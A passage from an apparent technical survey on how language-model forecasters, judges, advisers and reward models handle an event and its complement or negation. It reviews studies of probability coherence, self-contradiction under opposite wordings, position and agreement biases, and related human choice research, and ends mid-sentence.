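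Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. One pair was rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair they asked separately for the probability of $A$, of $B$, of both, of either, and of each one without the other. They never asked for plain "not $A$", so their results are not a test of complementarity. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as

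$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

Expressions with as many plus terms as minus terms averaged close to zero. The more the plus terms outnumbered the minus terms, the further above zero their values were, as also happens when psychologists ask people such questions. Larger models deviated less.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern as a pull towards 0.5. In their model, a forecaster has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$ but reports, on average,

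$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

as if it had drawn $N$ samples of the event and blended them with a prior of strength $\beta$ centred on 0.5. With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, the report is $0.8\theta + 0.1$. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for $A$, 0.2 for $B$ without $A$, and 0.5 for either. The forecaster reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the expression above comes to 0.10 instead of zero.

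Comparing the forecasts for an event and its complement does not reveal the same pull. The forecaster reports 0.34 for $A$ and 0.66 for its complement, which add up to 1. A model can therefore pass every negation test and still have this fault.

Zhu and Griffiths also sent each prompt five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Random variation will therefore produce the widest gaps between complementary forecasts near 0.5, where a constant agreement bias is also easiest to see.

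### Fourteen linked questions

Andrews and Sarkar tested complements as part of a larger set of related forecasts. They showed a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined in 16 ways, which gives 14 events after excluding "none of them" and "any of them". They asked the model about one event per query, without access to its other answers.

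The 14 events form seven pairs of complements, but forecasts can be incoherent even if the probabilities in every pair sum to 1. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything meets that condition, yet it gives the four separate ranges a total probability of 2 instead of 1. A bettor who sells it a quarter of a ticket on each range collects 0.50 and pays out 0.25. This guaranteed profit of 0.25 per unit staked is larger than the one available against any model in the study.

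The study covers 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), 15 models and 365,100 answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave 345,500 of the answers because Andrews and Sarkar used it for all their experiments on how to ask the questions. It had the lowest average profit, 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199. The profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, so on average GPT-OSS-120B's answers needed to change by at most 0.2 percentage points, while at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's had to change by about 20 points.

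These figures also limit how far the probabilities of an event and its complement can be from summing to 1. The profit from one such pair is half that error, and it can't exceed the profit from all 14 events. GPT-OSS-120B's sums were therefore off by at most 0.004 on average. For Mistral the limit is 0.40, which is not very informative because most of its profit could come from other relations.

GPT-OSS-120B was still not perfectly coherent. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could explain no more than 0.00005. The model dates from August 2025 but did better than much newer models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

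The models differed far less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. Next-day returns are close to unpredictable, which leaves little room to do better. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster that knew only the shape of the curve would score about 0.205. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

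Harder questions made even GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 on questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead. Adding questions about two stocks together raised the profit by 0.0024 over questions about each stock alone. Part of such a rise is automatic, since extra events can only increase the profit. But when all sets had eight events, those with tighter logical links still gave a higher profit, by 0.001 when the links were between two stocks and by 0.002 when they were between two days.

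### Asking the questions together

Much of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's answers depended on asking about each event separately. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about an event and its complement in one query, the profit fell but didn't vanish, presumably because the answers still had to add up across different queries. When they asked about all 14 events at once, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Pairing events that were not complements raised the profit, so putting two questions in one query isn't enough.

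Fluri and colleagues had tried something similar with a single question, telling the model to write the opposite question first and then answer both. The share of GPT-4's pairs that were inconsistent by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.6% to 37.1%. But large mismatches between paraphrases became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3% for GPT-4 and from 30.8% to 41.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

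The side effect suggests a limit to joint questioning. A model that has just written 0.7 for a claim can subtract to get 0.3 for the complement. The pair is then coherent, but the 0.7 is no better founded, and a different wording may still produce 0.6 and 0.4. People tend to ask these models one question at a time, in separate conversations, which is why Andrews and Sarkar made separate queries their standard procedure.

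Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute, since GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeats its answer and averaging therefore lowers the profit only modestly.

Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the seven notes raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. A gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a statement of optimism about the stock raised it most. Mentions of a morning coffee and of a phone battery at 70% also raised it. Such a note can easily break complementarity because it accompanies both questions. If it moves the forecasts of a rise and of no rise towards 70%, their total exceeds 1. On the log-odds scale this is an increase in $B$, even though the model has no general tendency to agree.

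Relevant information could also do harm. A news headline about the company raised the profit considerably, and the company's name raised it slightly. Giving the model a count of how many of the 60 returns fell in each range lowered the profit, but instructing the model to make that count and start from it raised the profit a lot. Andrews and Sarkar ran these experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may react differently.

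When a system asks one model about a claim and another about its complement, the two probabilities may not sum to 1, even if each model is coherent. Suppose one model would give the claim 0.7 and its complement 0.3, and another would give each 0.5. If the system asks the first model about the claim and the second about the complement, it gets 0.7 and 0.5, which sum to 1.2. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) derives the size of this error when a system assigns questions to coherent models at random. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of the models' forecasts for the claim. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the typical error is 0.14.

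Kotawala tested the theory on 1,876 sets of linked questions with four models. The theory's predictions came within 7% of the observed mismatch for three of the four kinds of relation, including negation. The mismatch can be much larger when there are more than two outcomes. For example, four specialist models each estimated the probability that the largest US IPO by an AI startup in 2026 would come from a different sector, and the four probabilities added up to 2.50. Giving the models retrieved documents, telling them about the other outcomes, or having another model combine the answers either failed to help or made the mismatch worse.

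A model can do much better when it forecasts every outcome of an event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a forecasting benchmark with questions such as who will win the NBA championship, tested whether models' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to about 1, and most models did very well.

### Consistency as a guide to accuracy

Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 yet, so it would be useful if a forecaster's consistency predicted its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions that had already resolved by comparing each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.36 on questions from news articles. On the news questions, forecasters with smaller negation violations tended to be slightly less accurate.

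Even the 0.60 correlation is weak evidence for the negation check in particular, because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55. A check on conditional forecasts, which requires the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ to equal the probability of both, correlated more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.71. A forecaster can pass the negation check, but not this one, by answering 50% to everything. All these correlations come from a small group of forecasters, after Paleka and colleagues removed those that did worse than always answering 50%.

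They also built ArbitrageForecaster to improve forecasts by making them consistent. It generates a question's negation, asks an ordinary forecaster (GPT-4o mini) about both, and combines the answers into one arbitraged probability. For example, answers of 0.7 for the question and 0.5 for its negation give about 0.60.

ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistent answers. When asked the negated question, it generates the negation of that question, which may be worded differently from the original and get a different forecast. Applying the procedure to its own output reduces the problem. Paleka and colleagues found that violations of the negation check fell with each layer, up to four, and fell more than violations of the other checks they treated this way. Each layer asks the layer below two questions, so four layers need 16 forecasts for one answer, plus the calls that write the negations.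 Because of the high cost, Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions.

Making forecasts consistent on one check did not reliably make them more consistent on the others, which include checks on conditional questions and on questions joined by "and" or "or". It also did not reliably improve their accuracy.

Moving two incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent pair always reduces their average squared error, but it can increase the error of one of them. An accuracy test that scores only the original question can therefore show no improvement. For example, if a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.16 if the claim is true, and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it is false. But if the claim is true, the squared error of the forecast for the claim alone rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

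### The newest models

The newest models give nearly consistent probabilities for an event and its plain complement when the prompt contains the evidence they need. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty pump or reports from news sources with known track records. Some versions stated every probability, and others used only words such as "usually". Potash asked each question in a separate call and checked whether the probabilities of an event and its complement, or of all the possible hidden causes, added up to 1. The median deviation from 1 was 2 percentage points or less for every model.

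A harder check used the law of total probability. In one set of records, a textile plant may close and a newspaper that reports on it may be careful or careless. The chance that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance must then be

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash asked the model for each of these numbers separately, then compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the chance implied by its other answers.

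| Model | Median miss when probabilities should sum to 1 (points) | Average gap on total probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.1 |

The first column pools complements with hidden causes, and a median can hide a minority of bad misses. Even so, these models did much better than o1-mini, and they did so when the questions were asked separately. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the difference. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest gaps on total probability and wrote the least reasoning, and when Potash reworded a question, the wording that led to more reasoning did not lead to more coherent answers.

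The models were most coherent when they could calculate the answer. When the pump and newspaper records stated every probability, the gaps on total probability were close to zero for all seven models. The gaps were largest when the records gave only verbal descriptions and the event required several linked claims to be true.

Models make larger errors in other tests that require estimates of a total and its parts. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a population into smaller groups, asked leading models for estimates about each group, and combined them. The combined figures often disagreed with the models' direct estimates for the whole population. When the models played members of the groups, the combined figures were often closer to data from real people than the direct estimates were. In Potash's tests, however, a model's direct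 answer was closer to the truth slightly more often than the one built from its estimates of the parts.

*Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked for the populations of US census areas and of the smaller areas that make them up. The sum of GPT-6.1 Sol's figures for the parts differed from its figure for the whole by a median of 12.0%, and Grok 4.7's by 12.6%. The test used counts rather than probabilities, and making several estimates add up to a total is harder than making two complementary probabilities add up to one. But GPT-6.1 Sol is also the model with a median error of zero in Potash's sums. Its good result there may not extend to forecasts about elections or wars, where the prompt contains no probabilities to calculate with.

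## Judges and advisers asked the opposite question

LLM judges usually return a verdict, not a probability, so unequal treatment of two opposite questions shows up as a contradiction. Hwang and colleagues counted the contradictions of 14 judges on four tasks. The items were 1,000 answers from TruthfulQA (questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods), 1,000 comments from the Jigsaw toxicity collection, 1,000 sentences from CoLA (a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English), and 300 responses to harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Each judge gave 6,600 verdicts, one for each of the two wordings on every item.

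The table shows, for nine of the judges, the share of items that got "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. The average counts the four tasks equally, although the jailbreak task has fewer items.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Agreement bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
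| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |

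All four Llama models leaned towards agreement and all four OpenAI models towards rejection, while the Qwen models were mixed. A bias score of zero means that a judge answered "yes" half the time, as a consistent judge would. The judges' average score is −1.3, although the paper's main text describes the scores as mean-centred.

GPT-5's bias is only −1.4 points, but the bias can't be large when contradictions are rare. Weighted by the number of items, GPT-5 contradicted itself on 4.7% of them. Since the bias is half the difference between double acceptances and double rejections, GPT-5 must have accepted both statements on about 1.0% of items and rejected both on about 3.7%. Nearly four in five of its contradictions were therefore double rejections. Llama 3.3 had the reverse proportions, accepting both statements on 6.6% of items and rejecting both on 1.8%.

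The smallest Llama contradicted itself for more than nine sentences in ten, giving the same answer whether it was asked if the sentence was "correct" or "incorrect". Random guessing would do this only half the time. Yet the model had almost no overall bias. A judge that ignores negation would produce this pattern. So would one that says "yes" to nearly every question about grammar and "no" to nearly every question about jailbreaks, because the bias score averages over tasks.

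Larger judges were generally more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 (14B) contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7B model from the same family. The 14B model was among the best on grammar, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

### How well the pairs match

Three of the pairs are complements: truthful and not truthful, toxic and non-toxic, grammatically correct and incorrect. When a judge contradicts itself on one of these pairs, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong, so its error rate across both wordings is at least half its inconsistency rate. For GPT-5 on truthfulness, the error rate is at least 2.8%, and any items it got wrong under both wordings would add to that.

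The jailbreak pair, "provide" and "avoid", are less exact opposites, since on one reading a judge may answer "no" to both. This was also GPT-5's worst task by a wide margin. Without it, GPT-5's average falls to 4.1% and GPT-5-mini's to 5.4%, which reverses their order. Some of the jailbreak answers contradict each other on any reading, though. GPT-5 said that a response describing a video game that glorified violence against civilians did provide concrete guidance, because it listed specific design elements. When the question used "avoid", GPT-5 said the same response avoided such guidance, because the description was too general.

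The truthfulness pair has a different weakness. Adding "not" is a safe way to negate a statement, but it makes the answer to a question ambiguous. Someone who replies "No" to "Is the answer not truthful?" may mean that the answer is truthful or that it isn't. "Is the text non-toxic?" is much less ambiguous. Average inconsistency across the 14 judges was 25% for truthfulness, 18% for toxicity and 17% for grammar. The ambiguity may explain part of that difference, but judging truth also takes knowledge that the smaller models lack.

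GPT-5-mini changed few of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, so chance explains little of its inconsistency. Hwang and colleagues did not test rewordings that don't reverse the question, such as "Does this text contain toxic language?" Some of the 5.7% could therefore come from sensitivity to wording in general, as much of o1-mini's inconsistency in forecasting did.

### Plain and negated questions about the same text

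Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on legal, medical and financial texts. One text is a message from someone who wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. The model has to categorise the message, and a typical pair of questions is "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other questions name a wrong category or add a premise that points towards one.

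The models answered between 52% and 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Answering "yes" every time would score 50%, because each plain question has a negated partner with the opposite answer. No model answered every question about even one text correctly, but this is a strict standard. Each text has about 63 questions on average, so even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on only about half the texts.

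Mistral 7B correctly answered every question whose right answer was "yes" on 30.8% of the texts, and every question whose right answer was "no" on none of them. For Llama 3.1 (8B) the figures were 19.2% and 0.3%. A strong agreement bias would produce this gap. The bias is not universal among small models, since Microsoft's two Phi models did slightly better on the "no" questions.

Two features of the test probably made the results worse. The models had to answer immediately, within eight tokens, whereas the judges in the study by Hwang and colleagues could reason first. Also, a model that agrees with the statement in "This is not a courts question, correct?" may reply "No, it isn't", which Kim and colleagues would count as a denial of the statement.

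Naming a category also influenced the models when they did not have to say "yes" or "no". They scored 55–62% on a neutral multiple-choice question, 70–90% when the question named the right category, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. Part of the apparent agreement bias may therefore be a tendency to choose whatever option the question mentions.

### "They should" and "they should not"

Moral advice has no answer key, so consistency is one of the few things a test can check. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model gets either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and answers "agree" or "disagree", then gives its reasons.

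Elkins and Chun count two answers as endorsing the robbery: agreeing that he should, and disagreeing that he should not. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across the wordings $f$:

$$\text{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f.$$

An index of 0 means the wording makes no difference, and an index of 1 means it completely reverses the verdict. If a model agrees with "should" at rate $p_0$ and with "should not" at rate $p_1$, its endorsement rates are $p_0$ and $1-p_1$. The index for this pair is $|p_0+p_1-1|$, which is the absolute sum error calculated with agreement rates instead of probabilities. The full index also covers two compound wordings, such as "He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store".

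| Models | Endorsement with "should" | Endorsement with "should not" | $p_0+p_1-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1–4B) | 24% | 77% | −0.54 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% | −0.08 |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | +0.16 |

The 77% is how often the small models disagreed with "should not". It does not show approval, because they agreed with "should not" 23% of the time and with "should" about as often, so they mostly rejected whichever statement they saw. The commercial models' answers changed less on average, but could still change a lot on a single dilemma. In the robbery case, endorsement by the US models went from 40% to 98%.

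One of the dilemmas also shows how confusing the endorsement scale can be. A soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians, and the small models endorsed firing 100% of the time under both simple wordings. On this scale, that means the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and never agreed that he should not, which is consistent, but Elkins and Chun describe it as ignoring the negation.

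"Should" and "should not" are contraries, so a model can consistently reject both, and only agreement with both is a clear fault. By this standard, the large swing in the small models might not be a contradiction, but the smaller shift in the Chinese models is one, because their two rates of agreement add up to more than 1 (1.16).

Elkins and Chun reply that the models almost never treated an act as merely permissible, doing so in only one of the 198 hand-coded responses. This is a good answer to the suggestion that optional acts explain the swing, because if a model had rejected both statements on those grounds, its explanation would presumably include that reason. But the statements still aren't complements, and the format had no way to record "optional" or the 23 coded responses that were undecided or refused to take a side. Elkins and Chun therefore treat the index as an upper limit on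 a model's instability.

A bigger problem is that, according to their hand coding, 39 (38%) of the 102 responses whose agree-or-disagree answer counted as endorsing the act did not really endorse it. Of those 39, 25 argued against it. A typical case would be a model that disagrees with "He should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery is wrong. The prompt did not specify what the model should agree or disagree with, so "disagree" may have meant disapproval of the robbery rather than disagreement with the sentence.

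After correction by the hand coding, endorsement across all the models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a slight fall instead of a rise, although the sample is small. Most of the jump from 24% to 77% is therefore probably not a change of moral view, but the jump still matters to anyone who relies on the verdict. The verdict contradicted the reasons in 32% of the coded responses from the small models, compared with 3–5% for the commercial models.

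Reasoning before answering seems to help, though the evidence comes from two versions of a single model. Over all four wordings, the index for Grok 4.1 was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, a reduction of 57%. With reasoning, the model's rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" added up to within 0.01 of 1, though misses in opposite directions on different dilemmas can cancel in that figure. In a test on seven models, the index rose when Elkins and Chun removed randomness from the answers by making the models always choose their most probable token.

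### A preference for "no"

A model's advice not to act may reflect caution, or just a bias towards answering "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) separated the two in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* by rewording dilemmas so that the same act was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no".

Suppose a nurse has discovered fraud at her hospital. A model answers "yes" to "Would you report it?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Would you stay silent?" 60% of the time. On average, it favors reporting in 45% of replies, which is a slight bias toward inaction. A separate bias toward answering "no" accounts for the gap between the two figures, lowering the first by 15 points and raising the second by 15.

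Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models showed both preferences. In the first of four studies, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered the same 13 dilemmas as 285 people. The second study used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants. People's answers stayed fairly stable across wordings, but the models answered "no" too often. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues noted that GPT-4o was an exception. The results were similar for everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

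The preference for "no" was absent from Llama 3.1 before chatbot training, so learning from text doesn't inevitably produce it. Llama's chat models leaned towards "no" on these dilemmas but towards "yes" in the judging tasks of Hwang and colleagues, so a leaning measured on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

### Two orders and two wordings

A judge's verdict on two texts depends on their order as well as their wording. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' verdicts on 1,120 pairs of answers before and after swapping the order. The verdict did not reverse as it should in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 (4B) and 76% for Llama 3 (8B). In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17.

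Asking "Which is worse?" as well as "Which is better?" makes wording a second possible source of error, alongside the order of the texts. To separate their effects, a researcher needs all four combinations of order and wording. Suppose a judge compares texts X and Y many times and names X in the following percentages of its replies.

| Question | X comes first | Y comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 80 | 60 |
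| Which is worse? | 40 | 40 |

Four influences can produce such numbers. Let $q$ be the judge's real preference for X, $f$ a habit of naming whichever text comes first, $g$ a habit of rating the first text more highly, and $n$ a habit of naming X whatever the question. If their effects simply add up, the percentages are:

| Question | X comes first | Y comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | $50+q+f+g+n$ | $50+q-f-g+n$ |
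| Which is worse? | $50-q+f-g+n$ | $50-q-f+g+n$ |

Four equations determine four unknowns. The preference $q$ is half the difference between the row averages, 70 and 40, or 15 points. The average of all four cells is 55, so $n$ is 5. The value of $f$ is half the difference between the column averages, 60 and 50, or 5, and $g = (80-60-40+40)/4$ is also 5.

The experiment needs both questions and both orders. With only "Which is better?", moving X to the front raises its share by 20 points, but a researcher can't tell whether the judge tends to name the first text or to think better of it. With only "Which is worse?", these two habits cancel, and the judge seems to have no position bias. A researcher who asks both questions but always puts X first would find that the judge calls X better 80% of the time and worse 40% of the time. Those shares total 120%, but the total falls to 110% when the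 order is balanced, so half of the 20-point excess over 100% comes from position.

When the percentages are close to 0 or 100, the effects add up better on the log-odds scale. A judge that ignores the word "worse" and answers as if the question said "better" will also have a large $n$. Its $n$ should vary with the quality of the texts from pair to pair, whereas the $n$ of a judge that tends to name, say, the longer text would vary with length.

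The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position has the most influence when two texts are about equally good. It also describes experiments by Shafiei and colleagues on arithmetic comparisons, where the right answer is known. Putting "more", "less" or "equal" into a question pulled models' answers towards that word. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices. The labels therefore have to stay the same in all four cells, or vary independently of both order and wording.

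### People who choose and reject the same option

People can also treat "better" and "worse" unequally. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked some participants which of two divorced parents should get custody of a child, and asked others which should be denied it. One parent was average in every respect. The other had strong advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as a lot of travel for work. This second parent was chosen by 64% of the participants awarding custody and by 55% of those denying it. The two figures add up to 119%, rather than the roughly 100% expected if participants had treated the questions as opposites.

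Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, so an option with plenty of both gives them reasons for either decision. In the notation of the table above, the more eventful option has a positive $n$. No participant answered both questions, so the experiment shows a mismatch between groups rather than a contradiction by any one person.

The result has been hard to replicate. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of Shafir's original problems to 1,026 people. The custody total was 101.8%. Only two of the eight problems clearly showed the original effect, and two others showed the opposite. The replication record in FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting* also lists an earlier large study that found a small effect in the opposite direction.

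Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, blame the old descriptions. When they asked people to rate the parents' attributes again, the supposedly neutral parent looked quite good, because average working hours and a stable social life had become attractive. With updated descriptions, the totals for the mixed parent were 128% and 119%.

Under a rival theory, accentuation, people weigh all differences more heavily when they choose than when they reject, because choosing calls for more justification. The shares of people choosing and rejecting a mixed option should then total more than 100% if the option is attractive and less than 100% if it is unattractive. This fits the replication, where 9% voted for the political candidate with both strong and weak points and 71% voted against that candidate, a total of 80%. The 2024 commentary *Accentuation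 explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* favours this theory over Shafir's.

The human experiments suggest checking whether LLM judges pick long or uneven texts too often, both when asked which of a pair is better and when asked which is worse. They don't suggest that the "yes" and "no" biases are simply copied from people. In the moral dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues, the human participants lacked the bias that the models showed.

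### Stereotypes turned around

"A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" make the same claim, so a consistent model should give them the same answer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses this pair to introduce a study of how wording affects tests for social bias. Many of the study's own pairs are less exact. For example, it treats "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two versions of one stereotype, although a person could coherently accept either without the other.

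Lim and colleagues measured framing disparity, which is a model's average bias under positive wordings minus its average bias under negative ones. They tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks. One benchmark, BBQ, describes two people and asks which one fits a description, with "Unknown" as a third option. They used only the scenarios that leave out the deciding information, so "Unknown" is always correct. A bias score of zero is ideal, and a positive score means the model's answers tend to follow the stereotype. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 0.9 on positive questions about disability and 13.1 on negative ones. Across the models, bias was about twice as large under negative wordings.

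The pattern reversed on a benchmark of open-ended requests that invite stereotyped answers. All eight models gave more harmful responses to positive wordings, perhaps because flattering stereotypes are harder to recognise. On a third benchmark, of yes-or-no decisions about people, the wording could change which group a model favoured. Gemma 3 (12B) slightly favoured non-binary people over men when "yes" was the favourable decision, and the reverse when "no" was. Each preference amounted to about five or six percentage points when the probability of a decision was near 50%.

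The correction method calls the model four times per question. The model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite wording, uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly, and then revises its first answer. On BBQ, this reduced the average size of the framing disparity by 92% and the average bias by 93%.

These reductions are less impressive than they look, because a model that answered "Unknown" to everything would score perfectly on both measures. Much of the gain also came without the opposite wording. For Llama 3.1 (8B) on disability, asking the model to revise its answer was enough to cut the disparity from 12.3 to 2.1, and the full method cut it to 0.2. On gender, the full method only cut the disparity from 3.9 to 2.5.

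The open-ended requests are a harder test because they offer no single safe option. On them, the same model's rate of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 2.6% under positive wordings and from 3.2% to 0.9% under negative ones. Positive wordings were about twice as likely as negative ones to produce a harmful response before the drop, and almost three times as likely after it.

### Setting a threshold on one wording

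Suppose a website removes every comment for which a judge answers "yes" to "Is this text toxic?" If it asked "Is this text non-toxic?" instead, it would remove the comments that got "no". Comments that get "yes" to both questions are removed only under the first wording, and comments that get "no" to both are removed only under the second. At GPT-5's average rates over the four tasks, the first wording would remove about 280 fewer comments out of every 10,000. That difference understates the number of people affected, because about 470 comments would be removed under one wording but not the other.

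The direction of the bias determines which mistakes become more common. A judge that leans towards "no" will miss more harmful responses when asked whether a response gives dangerous guidance, and raise more false alarms when asked whether it avoids such guidance. Replacing a GPT judge with a Llama judge could therefore change the number of alarms even with the same wording and responses.

Numerical scores have the same problem. For example, a judge might remove comments with a toxicity probability of at least 0.7 and have an agreement bias of 0.42 on the log-odds scale. If a comment's unbiased probability of being toxic is 0.69, the judge would answer 0.77 when asked whether it is toxic and 0.41 when asked whether it is non-toxic. It would remove the comment after the first question but keep it after the second, because 0.41 implies a toxicity probability of only 0.59.

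Choosing the threshold with human-labelled examples largely fixes this, as long as the examples use the same judge, task and wording as the final system. The threshold then offsets a constant bias. It stops being valid when someone updates the model or rewrites the prompt, even if the new question seems equivalent.

Limits on a model's bias or instability need similar care. Llama 3.1 (8B) would pass a limit of 5 on the BBQ disability score with positive questions and fail it with negative ones. Elkins and Chun suggest that people review important judgments when a model's index is 0.20 or more, and confirm every judgment when it is 0.50 or more. They say these boundaries only describe their 16 models and need validation.

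They also propose asking both wordings and sending contradictions to a person, but they have not tested this. It would double the number of calls and, at GPT-5's rates, send about one item in twenty for review. The check can only catch errors that change with the wording. If a judge calls a harmless joke toxic and also denies that it is non-toxic, the two answers agree and the joke is removed without review.

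## Reward models asked for the best and the worst

A judge that answers "yes" to two opposite questions has contradicted itself. A reward model only returns scores, so testing its consistency first requires a rule that the scores should satisfy. The rule can't be that the scores under opposite prompts add up to a fixed total.

### Margins instead of totals

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. Training only fits those predictions to people's actual choices, so it doesn't determine the constant. A model could add 50 points to every score for a "best" prompt and subtract 50 from every score for a "worst" prompt, and it would fit its training data equally well.

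The argument does not cover models that learn from ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that such training penalises the gap between a response's score and its rating, so adding a constant to the scores makes the fit worse. But ratings for opposite questions needn't sum to a fixed value either, since "That depends on your values" might be rated helpful as an answer to both.

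In practice, the constants aren't arbitrary even in models trained without ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the highest-scoring 30% overall. When they first subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, the human helpfulness ratings of the kept responses fell for all six main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was largest for two models trained only on pairwise choices, so their scores evidently carried some information about which prompts had good responses, although the formula didn't require this.

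The margin between two responses to the same prompt is free of the constant, so margins are what a test should compare. Suppose that $P$ is a true claim. Asked whether $P$ is true, "yes" outscores "no" by 2.0. Asked whether $P$ is false, "no" outscores "yes" by 0.5. Both preferences are correct, but they imply that people would prefer the right answer with probability 0.88 in the first case and only 0.62 in the second. The log-odds split from earlier gives

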